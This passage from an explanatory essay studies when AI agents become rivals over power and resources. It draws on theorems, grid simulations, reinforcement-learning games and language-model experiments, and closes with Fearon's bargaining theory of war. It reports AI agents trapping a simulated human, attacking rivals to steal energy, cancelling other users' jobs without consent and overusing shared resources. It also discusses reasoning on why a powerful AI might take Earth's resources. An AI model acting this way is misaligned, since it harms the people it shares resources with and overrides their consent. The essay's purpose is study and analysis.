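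Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much POWER as in its best case, though this can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet and both prefer the park to the station. If each expects the other at the station, each does best to go there, and each has less POWER than if both had chosen the park. So even agents with the same goal need to coordinate. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that POWER becomes scarcer as players' interests diverge, but they proved only the constant-sum case.

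Another problem is that adding different players' payoffs may be meaningless. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory represent preferences, and that each player's scale is arbitrary. If we multiply Alice's payoffs in matching pennies by 100, she and Bob have exactly the same reasons to choose heads or tails as before. But the payoffs now total 99 when she wins and −99 when he does, so the game is no longer constant-sum and the theorem no longer applies as stated. Rescaling doesn't change the fact that no outcome is better than another for both players. The theorem is useful for any two-player game that could be rescaled to have a constant sum, but its "total POWER" depends on the scale.

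The same article warns against confusing a fixed stock of resources with a constant-sum game. Theft moves property from one person to another without creating any, but the victim may lose far more than the thief gains. Land on Earth is limited, so an agent with more leaves less for the rest, but two agents may both prefer dividing the land to fighting over it. That would be impossible if their interests were completely opposed.

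When a game has three or more players, some of them can gain by cooperating even if the total payoff is fixed. We can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum game by adding a third player who loses whatever the other two gain between them. The first two still have every reason to cooperate that they had before. Alliances could therefore form in a world where total power is fixed, though they might or might not include people.

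### Unrelated goals on a small grid

The more important case for AI lies between identical and opposed goals, where two agents want things that have nothing to do with each other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, and an earlier set of experiments, studied it by simulation. One of their agents represents a human and the other a powerful AI. They live on a grid of nine cells, three by three, and can both be in the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The procedure has four steps:

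1. Draw a reward function for each agent. Every joint state gets a random reward between 0 and 1.
2. Let the human learn the best policy for its rewards while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built it yet and it were just part of nature.
3. Freeze the human's policy, and let the AI learn the best policy for its own rewards against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average how well each agent does from each joint state. This average is its POWER there.

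The human's policy is frozen to reflect the assumption that an AI will learn so much faster than people that they will seem to be standing still. The human's POWER is therefore the value of a policy that was best before the AI arrived and may no longer be. Stavrianos's definition instead calculates every player's POWER on the assumption that the player makes its best reply.

The last step is to correlate the two agents' POWER across the 81 states. A positive correlation means that states that are better for one agent's prospects tend to be better for the other's, while a negative correlation means they tend to be worse for the other's.

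When both agents always had the same rewards, the correlation was exactly 1. The human benefited when the AI was in the centre, where the AI had more moves available. The human even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.9206) than when their positions were swapped (0.9139), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal.

When the rewards were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because neither agent had a goal of opposing the other.

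They then mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. This probability was also the correlation between the agents' goals. As it increased, the correlation between their POWER rose from −0.5, reaching zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. So on this grid, the agents' goals had to be slightly similar to keep one agent's power from tending to come at the other's expense.

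The result is surprising because the agents could pass through each other and neither could block the other. It arises because each joint state has its own reward, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one is. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. An AI with many available moves can steer both of them toward the states it prefers, which are no better than average for the human.

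The conflict would have vanished if each agent had cared only about its own position. Each agent's POWER would then have depended only on where it was, so the correlation across all 81 states would have been exactly zero. The experiment therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals tend to be rivals when each has preferences about things the other controls, not that they are rivals wherever they meet. People often have such preferences and AI systems could too, but that is an additional assumption.

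A negative correlation also doesn't by itself give an agent a motive for aggression. On the small grid, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, because the AI could exploit the human's frozen policy from almost anywhere. Although the human would have gained from confining the AI, the AI would have gained little by doing the same, and most of the harm to the human was a side effect.

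### When the agents can block each other

This changed when Harris and simonsdsuo moved the agents to a 31-cell maze and stopped them from sharing a cell. The agents still had independent rewards. The effect of the new rule depended on how much weight they gave to future rewards.

| Discount factor | Correlation of POWER, agents can overlap | Correlation of POWER, agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
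| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Among short-sighted agents, the rule against overlapping reduced the conflict. Each agent had fewer immediate moves when the other stood next to it, so both did better by keeping apart. In one example where the agents could overlap, the human had more POWER with the AI beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with the AI farther away at a junction (0.653). When they couldn't overlap, the human had less POWER with the AI beside it (0.640) than with the AI at the junction (0.651), because the AI beside it blocked the way.

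Among far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right. Although nobody had given the AI a goal of trapping anyone, it had its highest POWER when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to trap the human there. The human had low POWER then. Trapping the human fits the definition of aggression better than anything on the small grid, because it disables another agent and benefits the AI.

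The value of blocking the corridor appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. An agent that barely values the future has little use for a trap whose benefits come slowly. This gives some support to the worry that longer planning can reveal reasons for aggression that did not show up in a more short-sighted system. But greater foresight alone had the opposite effect, since far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones when overlapping was allowed.

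There are several reasons not to read these numbers as estimates for the real world:

- The human never adapts. A person whom a robot had trapped once would stay out of the corridor, and might try to trap the robot. The frozen policy rules out both learning and retaliation.
- The rewards are random and spread evenly over all states. The experimenters note that real rewards are usually sparser, and most goals that people give to machines are not random at all.
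- The figure of 0.2 depends strongly on the way of mixing goals. Under the method used, POWER at each state is just a weighted average of its values in the identical and independent cases. Another method could give a different threshold.
- A correlation can hide the outcomes that matter most. Two agents might agree about nearly every state while the AI's favourite is the human's worst. The AI would go there, and the high correlation would be no comfort.

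Harris and simonsdsuo ran hundreds of experiments but say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. In early tests, they also found that the results depended quite strongly on the policy they gave the AI while the human was learning. A human that learned beside a predictable AI was easier to exploit later than one that learned beside an AI moving at random.

Turner has since objected to a more basic assumption in this line of work, that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He calls this a misconception in a note on his copy of Stavrianos's post. Rewards during training shape an agent's behaviour, but they don't necessarily become its goals. The grid results are evidence about agents that act optimally for a given reward function, and weaker evidence about systems that training has only pushed in that direction.

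### Helping one person at another's expense

Rivalry can also arise without random rewards or preferences about where others stand. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that serves one person in a space it shares with others. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant is not hostile to them and may not even represent their need for rooms.

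Their measure is empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions carry about the states that follow. A bystander has influence only if its choice of action changes what happens next. Unlike POWER, empowerment isn't averaged over goals. The researchers train an assistant to increase its user's empowerment, then compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If the bystander's empowerment is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered it.

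Some of the assistant's actions help the user and hurt the bystander, while others may help both. By their theorem, the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the trained assistant chooses the harmful actions often enough that the losses outweigh anything the bystander gains elsewhere. This is close to a tally of gains and losses, so experiments are needed to show how often it happens. Yang and colleagues generated many small grids with walls and boxes, in which the user and the bystander each tried to reach their own goal cells and the assistant could move boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 percent of the grids, depending on the conditions.

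The user and the bystander had unrelated goals here, and neither cared where the other was. They became rivals because they shared a space where moving a box out of one person's way could put it in the other's. But on the same grids, the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Sharing a space can therefore make conflict possible without making it inevitable. Like the human in the maze, the bystander followed a fixed policy and never learned to work around the assistant.

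Most of this harm would be a side effect rather than a means, because the scheduling assistant would achieve its goal just as well if the team found rooms elsewhere. A team with nowhere to meet is still harmed, but giving even a small weight to the team's interests could lead the assistant to choose another free room.

### Taking resources from places an agent doesn't care about

An agent can also harm others by using what they depend on. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent whose world is divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent values the final state of each region separately and picks the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if no change there affects that total.

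Resources link the regions, because the agent can use what it gets from one in another. The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces additional ones. Building solar panels is an example, because it uses energy at first but the panels eventually produce more than was used. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

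Three theorems follow, each with a stronger conclusion or a weaker assumption than the last:

- If an indifferent agent can fit a cheap lunch into an optimal plan using only resources the plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan draws resources from the region. Taking them costs nothing, so the agent has no reason not to.
- If the new resources also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan draws on the region.
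- This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that any change in the region could matter to it.

Suppose an agent can achieve 100 units of value elsewhere without a region's resources and 108 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 5 units to the agent, every optimal plan uses the region's resources. If the difference is worth 10, the third theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will use them. It might still do so if that left the region in a state it valued highly enough.

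An agent leaves a region alone if nothing there yields a net gain, if it has no use for more resources, or if it values the region's present state more than what it could get by changing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore argue that a powerful AI would not ignore us just because there is so much more energy in space. An agent can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and still want Earth's, unless taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter store roughly ten times that amount.

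This conclusion is right within the model, but the model makes it easier to reach by assuming that the agent can act everywhere at once and so never has to put off one project to work on another. A real agent with a limited number of machines might send them all to the asteroids first. It would then have a reason to postpone taking Earth's resources, though not to give them up forever.

An agent that cares about a region may still change it in ways its inhabitants dislike. In a toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many as possible to be 1. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, which is enough to flip another bit. Suppose our region contains 1, 0, 1, 0 and another contains four 0s. An agent that cares only about the other region burns all four of our bits and uses the energy to turn the other four into 1s. An agent that cares about our region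 too will also change it, turning bits into 1s or burning them until at most one 0 is left. If we liked the 0s, we lose in both cases. To protect us, the agent has to value roughly what we value about our region.

The theorems show that the agent will take some action that yields resources. That action could be trading with the inhabitants, so the theorems don't prove that the agent will plunder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent will trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more than force or other means would. They expect this to stop being true if a machine becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but that is a judgement about costs and benefits that doesn't follow from the theorems.

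The model also includes other agents only as part of how a region responds to what the agent does, and the agent can predict those responses perfectly. If a region's inhabitants destroyed some of the machines sent there, the plan would no longer return everything it used, so it would not be a "cheap lunch" and the theorems would not apply. The model can't represent an attack on the agent's property in another region, because one region affects another only through the resources the agent chooses to move. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest extending the model to worlds where similarly powerful agents compete for resources. In such a world, what an agent gains by taking something depends on whether the owner can defend it.

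## How scarcity and the rewards of joint work shape learned behaviour

In the maze experiments, only the AI adapted to the other agent. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues had already trained two agents at the same time, in simple video games where each agent's behaviour affected how much the other could earn. Nobody told the agents to fight or cooperate. Each used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and learned by trial and error to collect more reward for itself. The agents were tiny by today's standards, but the experiments showed that the same learning method can produce peaceful or aggressive behaviour depending on the environment.

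### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple grows back in the same place after a fixed delay. The agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to get apples the other agent would otherwise take.

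The experimenters varied how long the apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

Leibo and colleagues confusingly call the removal time "conflict-cost". A longer removal is worse for the victim, but it does the attacker no harm and gives it more time alone with the apples. As one would expect, a higher "conflict-cost" led to more conflict.

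To find out which standard game Gathering resembles, the researchers took policies that agents had learned in the most and least peaceful settings and played them against each other. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which greed and fear are both reasons to be aggressive. Greed is a reason because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Fear is a reason because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

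### What a hit is worth

A small calculation shows why scarcity matters. Suppose apples appear at a rate of r per step and an agent can pick at most h per step. Two agents that leave each other alone get half the apples each, unless that is more than they can pick. An agent that is alone can get all of them, up to the same limit. For every step that the rival is away, the attacker gains:

gain per step = min(h, r) − min(h, r/2)

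Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If a hit removes the rival for N steps, the attacker gains N times this amount. The gain is zero once r reaches 2h, because each agent is then already picking as fast as it can. This matches the result in Gathering, where agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back very quickly.

The attacker also loses the apples it could have picked while chasing and aiming. Suppose h is 0.2 and the attacker spends 10 steps removing the rival, picking nothing in that time.

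| Apples per step (r) | Gain per step of removal | Apples forgone while aiming | Net gain if removal lasts 25 steps | Net gain if removal lasts 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.75 | +2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.25 | +1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At 0.3 apples per step, attacking is a mistake if the removal lasts 25 steps and worthwhile if it lasts 50. At 0.4, it is a mistake however long the removal lasts.

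The gain from an attack is largest when r equals h, so that one agent could just manage to pick every apple. Below that, more scarcity leaves less to win, though the attacker also gives up less by aiming. With no apples, removing a rival achieves nothing. The model does not include the rival's response. A rival that dodges makes aiming take longer, and one that fires back may remove the attacker first.

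### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it, the capture radius, gets a reward. Each wolf gets more from a joint capture than it would from capturing the prey alone. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

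The wolves hunted together more when the experimenters increased the team reward or widened the capture radius. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

In an invented example, a lone hunt takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1, or 0.05 per step. A joint hunt that takes 40 steps, because the wolves have to find each other, must give each wolf more than 2 to be better than hunting alone. A wider capture radius makes it easier for both wolves to be close enough for the hunt to count as joint. If that cuts the joint hunt to 30 steps, any team reward above 1.5 is enough.

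Defection in Wolfpack means hunting alone, which is not aggression, but the game is useful here because it gives each agent a reason to keep the other around. In Gathering, the other agent only takes apples, so an attacker loses nothing by removing it. A wolf that lost its partner would also lose the chance of a team reward. Gallow had this kind of loss in mind when he argued that an agent might have fewer options after disempowering humans. The size of the loss depends on how much the partner contributes, which the experimenters could set in Wolfpack. Depending on the settings, they found all three standard games.

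### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves while keeping the games the same.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing future rewards more | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Learning from a larger store of past experience | Less firing | Less lone hunting |
| A larger neural network | More firing | Less lone hunting |

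In Gathering, patience probably encourages attacks because an attacker gives up apples now to get more later. In the case above, with 0.2 apples per step and a removal of 25 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the later apples worth 2.01 at the start of the attack and the apples forgone while aiming worth 0.96, so attacking is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later apples are worth only 0.32 and the forgone apples 0.65, so it isn't. This fits the maze experiments, where only far-sighted agents valued the trap.

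This reasoning doesn't explain why patient wolves cooperated less in Wolfpack. The delay in that game comes from waiting for a partner, so one would expect patient wolves to cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues don't explain the result. Patience can also support cooperation when agents respond to how others treated them earlier, so it has no fixed effect on aggression.

The second row of the table is easier to explain. An agent with a larger store of experience has seen more of the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, this improves both its aiming and its dodging, but dodging improves more, so attacks become less rewarding. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

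Network size had opposite effects in the two games because a larger network made the agents better at learning the harder behaviour, which was aggression in the apple game and cooperation in Wolfpack. An agent can collect apples peacefully with almost no attention to the other agent, but hitting the other agent with the beam requires tracking a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination.

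This is evidence against the idea that more capable agents will generally be more aggressive, and equally against the idea that they will generally be more cooperative, because greater ability helps agents do whichever is rewarded. The effect of ability may also disappear once agents can easily do both, as today's language models can in games this simple. Their behaviour would then depend on the payoffs and on what they value.

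### Fighting over a stock that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but agents can use them up in the game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two are nearby, and no chance if there are none. If agents strip an area completely, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that takes any agent it hits out of play for 25 steps.

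A single agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. When a group learned together, its behaviour went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents saw no benefit in firing and mostly stopped.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, sometimes by the middle of an episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.
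- After about 1,500 episodes, they learned to remove rivals when apples were very scarce, and later did so when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

Violence helped the group because it always kept some agents out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of an episode. *Gossip Agents* describes the same pattern and attributes the apples' recovery to agents excluding competitors rather than voluntarily holding back. Conservation was a side effect of each attacker trying to get apples for itself. A limit on how many apples each agent could take might have protected the supply without fighting, but these agents had no way to agree on one.

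It is not obvious why attacking benefits an agent in a large group. If twelve agents share scarce apples equally and one removes another, its share rises from a twelfth to an eleventh. The other ten get the same increase without taking time to aim. By the same calculation as before, the attack is worthwhile only if the removal lasts more than eleven times as long as the aiming. If a removal lasts 25 steps, the attacker would have to aim in two steps or fewer.

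Attacking becomes much more attractive if the attacker can keep what it gains. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and usually left enough apples there for regrowth. It collected more than the others, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map. An agent that holds territory doesn't have to share its gains with other survivors, so it has a reason to look after the apples.

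Giving every agent a beam and adding walls made the results less equal, because an agent could defend a room with one entrance. On a map where one room was richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to keep others out stayed ahead throughout training. With more entrances or no walls, being first gave no lasting advantage.

Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many other agents used the beam. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for everyone to attack. The average harvest was highest when seven players didn't attack, so some fighting was better for the group than none, but each agent had reason to attack even when the group already had more fighting than was best for it.

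*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners, and includes several games about property. In the two Territory games, agents claim blocks that start to give rewards after 100 steps, at an average of 0.01 points per step. A hit from the beam removes an agent for the rest of the episode and frees everything it had claimed. Two hits on a block destroy it permanently.

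Permanent removal makes an early attack much more valuable than a late one. Suppose an agent removes its neighbour and claims ten of the freed blocks by step 200 of a 1,000-step episode. The blocks start producing points at step 300 and produce about 70 by the end. If the agent claims them after step 900, it gets no points from them.

In Territory: Rooms, each player starts in its own walled room, so keeping the peace is easy. But an agent that invades another room leaves its own undefended. This can make invading the best action for neighbours that would otherwise have stayed at home, and the fighting can spread, destroying the blocks that everyone wants. The Melting Pot results measure how much reward the agents collected, not how often fights spread in this way.

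### Overuse among language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models often involve shared resources, and many of the failures are overuse rather than attacks. An agent that takes too many fish harms others as a side effect, while one that sinks a rival's boat harms the rival in order to get more fish. Better information or a rule about shares may be enough to prevent overuse, but preventing attacks may also require defences.

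Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents overusing a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had to manage job queues for the system, and when they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through and did not need the others to fail, but the flooded queue was bad for all of them.

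Agents can also overuse a resource because they reasonably believe that restraint is useless. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in an orchard where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Each team was five copies of one model, and every team exhausted its orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 made its orchard last longest by waiting for regrowth, but from the third of five rounds its agents mostly concluded that others would take whatever they left. When one copy played with four other models, it stopped waiting and did no better than they did.

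The same model behaved differently in Guo and colleagues' second game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. It kept cleaning when some of the others almost stopped, which kept the apples growing but lowered its own score. One agent can clean the river for everybody, but in the orchard it can't save apples that four others are free to pick. Giving up restraint in the orchard therefore looks more like a defence against being exploited than like greed.

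Agents don't always crowd a resource out of selfishness. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents chose between a server that could complete six jobs per round and one that could complete two. In one test, nine agents had jobs left in the final round and learned that the larger server was working again. When they were also given an explanation of how servers recover, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all chose the larger server in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight.

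Nine agents were competing for six places on one server, so each had a two-thirds chance of success. Any one of them would have done better by switching to the other server, which was empty and would certainly have accepted the job. The agents had identical information and made identical choices. For two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, spread the requests more evenly. An agent that thought harder about its own advantage might have helped the group, since greater conflict of interest was not the problem here.

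### When agents interfere with each other's work

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found overuse and interference in the same experiment. They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent, called a coordinator, that served everyone. In one setting, agents working for different researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically, so if the agents did nothing, the budget could go to jobs that never finished.

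When the agents could send messages, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Much of the shortfall came from agents not acting. In teams of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did.

The software allowed any agent to cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with interference usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. As in the apple game, stopping some users left more of a scarce resource for the rest.

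It is hard to say how much of this was aggression. An agent that cancels someone's work to free tokens for its own user is robbing them in the sense used here, but it may be trying to help the group if it cancels a job because the job's owner said it could wait until Friday. Paliskara and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether there had been consent, and did not check its judgements against human ones. Still, Opus 5 behaved very differently from the GPT and Qwen agents, though all of them faced the same kind of shortage.

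Some of the teams' failures had causes other than opposed interests. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a full clinic by moving and rebooking routine patients. Clearer instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. As in Wolfpack, agents worked together better partly because joint work was made easier.

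### Attacks and exclusion under scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models an explicit option to kill. Agents lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy or attack another agent to steal its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not instruct the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere.

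GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent. The other GPT models and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, which makes it doubtful that the attacks came from a stable desire to survive. These are old models, and the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials.

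An attack in this test steals energy, while a hit in Gathering only removes a rival. An agent gains nothing by removing a rival where no new resources grow, but stealing 20 units of energy could keep it alive for up to 20 more steps. Robbery can therefore be worthwhile when new resources are scarce, even if excluding rivals is pointless.

Attacking can also be a poor way to survive. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a case from a simulation with scarce resources, in which an agent prompted to value its own survival and reproduction repeatedly attacked another agent with the same prompt. The attacker reasoned that the other agent was its most dangerous competitor. The victim never fought back, but the attacker became isolated and a coalition of other agents killed it. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show a risk that the two-player calculation leaves out.

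Scarcity may also encourage less direct ways of exploiting others. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents low on stock in a simulated market had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages. When other models judged the messages, the estimates fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and both were consistent with no effect. The agents might have misled others to get stock, or they might have just checked their facts less carefully.

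Language models don't always exclude others when they have the means and a reason. In GovSim, a 2024 test discussed in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups failed to preserve the shared resource. In a later version, five agents share a fishery, write rules as small programs and vote on them. The rules can penalise large catches or expel a member. In the hardest setting, harvesting can't support all five agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that agents readily drafted rules to remove members but almost never passed them. The trained agents in the apple game couldn't vote on removals and had no concern for the agents they removed.

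In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a program that all ten players in a version of Gathering would run, and to improve it after seeing the results. When the only feedback was the average reward, one resulting program divided the map into strips but also fired at rivals and chased wounded ones. When the feedback included measures such as equality and peace, a model wrote a program that gave each player the area it could reach first and never fired.

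The instruction in both cases was to maximise the average reward per player. Every player ran the same program, so a hit could help one player only by removing another, and chasing wasted steps that both could have spent picking apples. Gemini's programs collected about 4.6 apples per step with either kind of feedback, close to the roughly 4.8 that the map could grow. Fighting could add almost nothing to that, and dividing the territory let every player keep harvesting.

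## Why rational agents usually prefer a deal to a fight, and when deals fail

Wars are wasteful, like the chases in Gallego's version of Gathering. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that we explain very little by saying that states fight because each expects to gain more than it loses, which was the usual answer. Both sides know they will lose something by fighting, so they could agree in advance on roughly the result they expect and avoid those losses. To explain why rational agents fight, we have to find what stops them from making that deal.

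### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 whether or not it wins.

- Fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A.
- Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B.

Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80 to a fight, and the splits that both prefer make up the bargaining range. A 70–30 split, for example, leaves each side 10 better off than fighting would. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, A's share can range from p − c_A to p + c_B. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

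Greater strength changes the terms of a deal but doesn't remove the reason to make one. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range of deals both sides would accept moves to between 80 and 100. Above 0.9, fighting has a negative expected value for B, and such unequal sides raise separate questions.

Rational agents in Fearon's model have a reason to avoid a fight, but they may still coerce each other into deals that leave one side much worse off than before. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, it demands just under 80. B accepts, even if it owned the whole prize to begin with. A mugger who gets a wallet by showing a knife has made this kind of deal, and it counts as aggression as defined here because he coerced his victim.

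The model assumes that there is a true probability of winning, that the prize can be divided, and that neither side likes to gamble. Fearon thought the last assumption reasonable for states, because few leaders would risk losing everything for an even chance of winning everything. But an AI's goal might be hard to achieve with only part of the prize. Suppose each side values a share of s at s²/100, so that the whole prize is worth 100 but half of it is worth only 25. To prefer a split to war, A would need a share of about 77 and B about 45, which add up to more than 100. They could still avoid war by drawing lots, with A having a 70 percent chance of getting everything. Each side would have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the damage of fighting.

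### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Suppose B puts A's chance of winning at 0.4 rather than 0.7. B now expects fighting to be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, while A still expects 60, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. With a smaller disagreement, they could still make a deal. If B put A's chance at 0.55, B would accept anything above 35, and any split giving A between 60 and 65 would work. No deal is possible when the gap between the estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, is larger than the combined costs of fighting.

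Perfectly rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this means they know different things. They could share what they know and find a deal. Fearon argues that they may not, because each side gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is, and sometimes wins more easily by seeming weaker.

One of his examples is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, its plan would have been less likely to work. Two AIs that could hack each other would have a similar problem. An AI can prove that it knows a flaw in its rival's software by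 describing it, but then the rival can fix the flaw.

War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose B would lose either 2 or 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome, and A doesn't know which. If the loss is 2, fighting is worth 28 to B, so B accepts a demand of up to 72. If the loss is 10, B accepts up to 80. A can safely demand 72. If A demands 80, it gets 80 when B's loss is 10, and a war worth 60 to A when B's loss is 2. If A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the loss is 10, demanding 80 is worth 75 on average, so A does better by demanding 80 and accepting a 25 percent chance of war.

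Asking B about its costs wouldn't help, because B would claim a cost of 2 either way. Similarly, before the First World War, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the warnings did little to change German minds. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". B's actions may be more convincing than its words. A state can show its determination by mobilising its troops, because a less determined state would avoid the risk, but the signal is convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

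### When one side can't be relied on to keep the deal

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one would have a reason to break the deal later, which is called a commitment problem. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

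In the bargaining model, a deal can fail when attacking first improves a side's chance of winning. The deal then lasts only if each side's share is worth more than what it would expect to get by attacking first.

| A's chance of winning if A attacks first | A's chance of winning if B attacks first | Value to A of attacking first | Value to B of attacking first | Lasting deals (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
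| 0.70 | 0.70 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 65 | 25 | 65 to 75 |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 75 | 35 | None |

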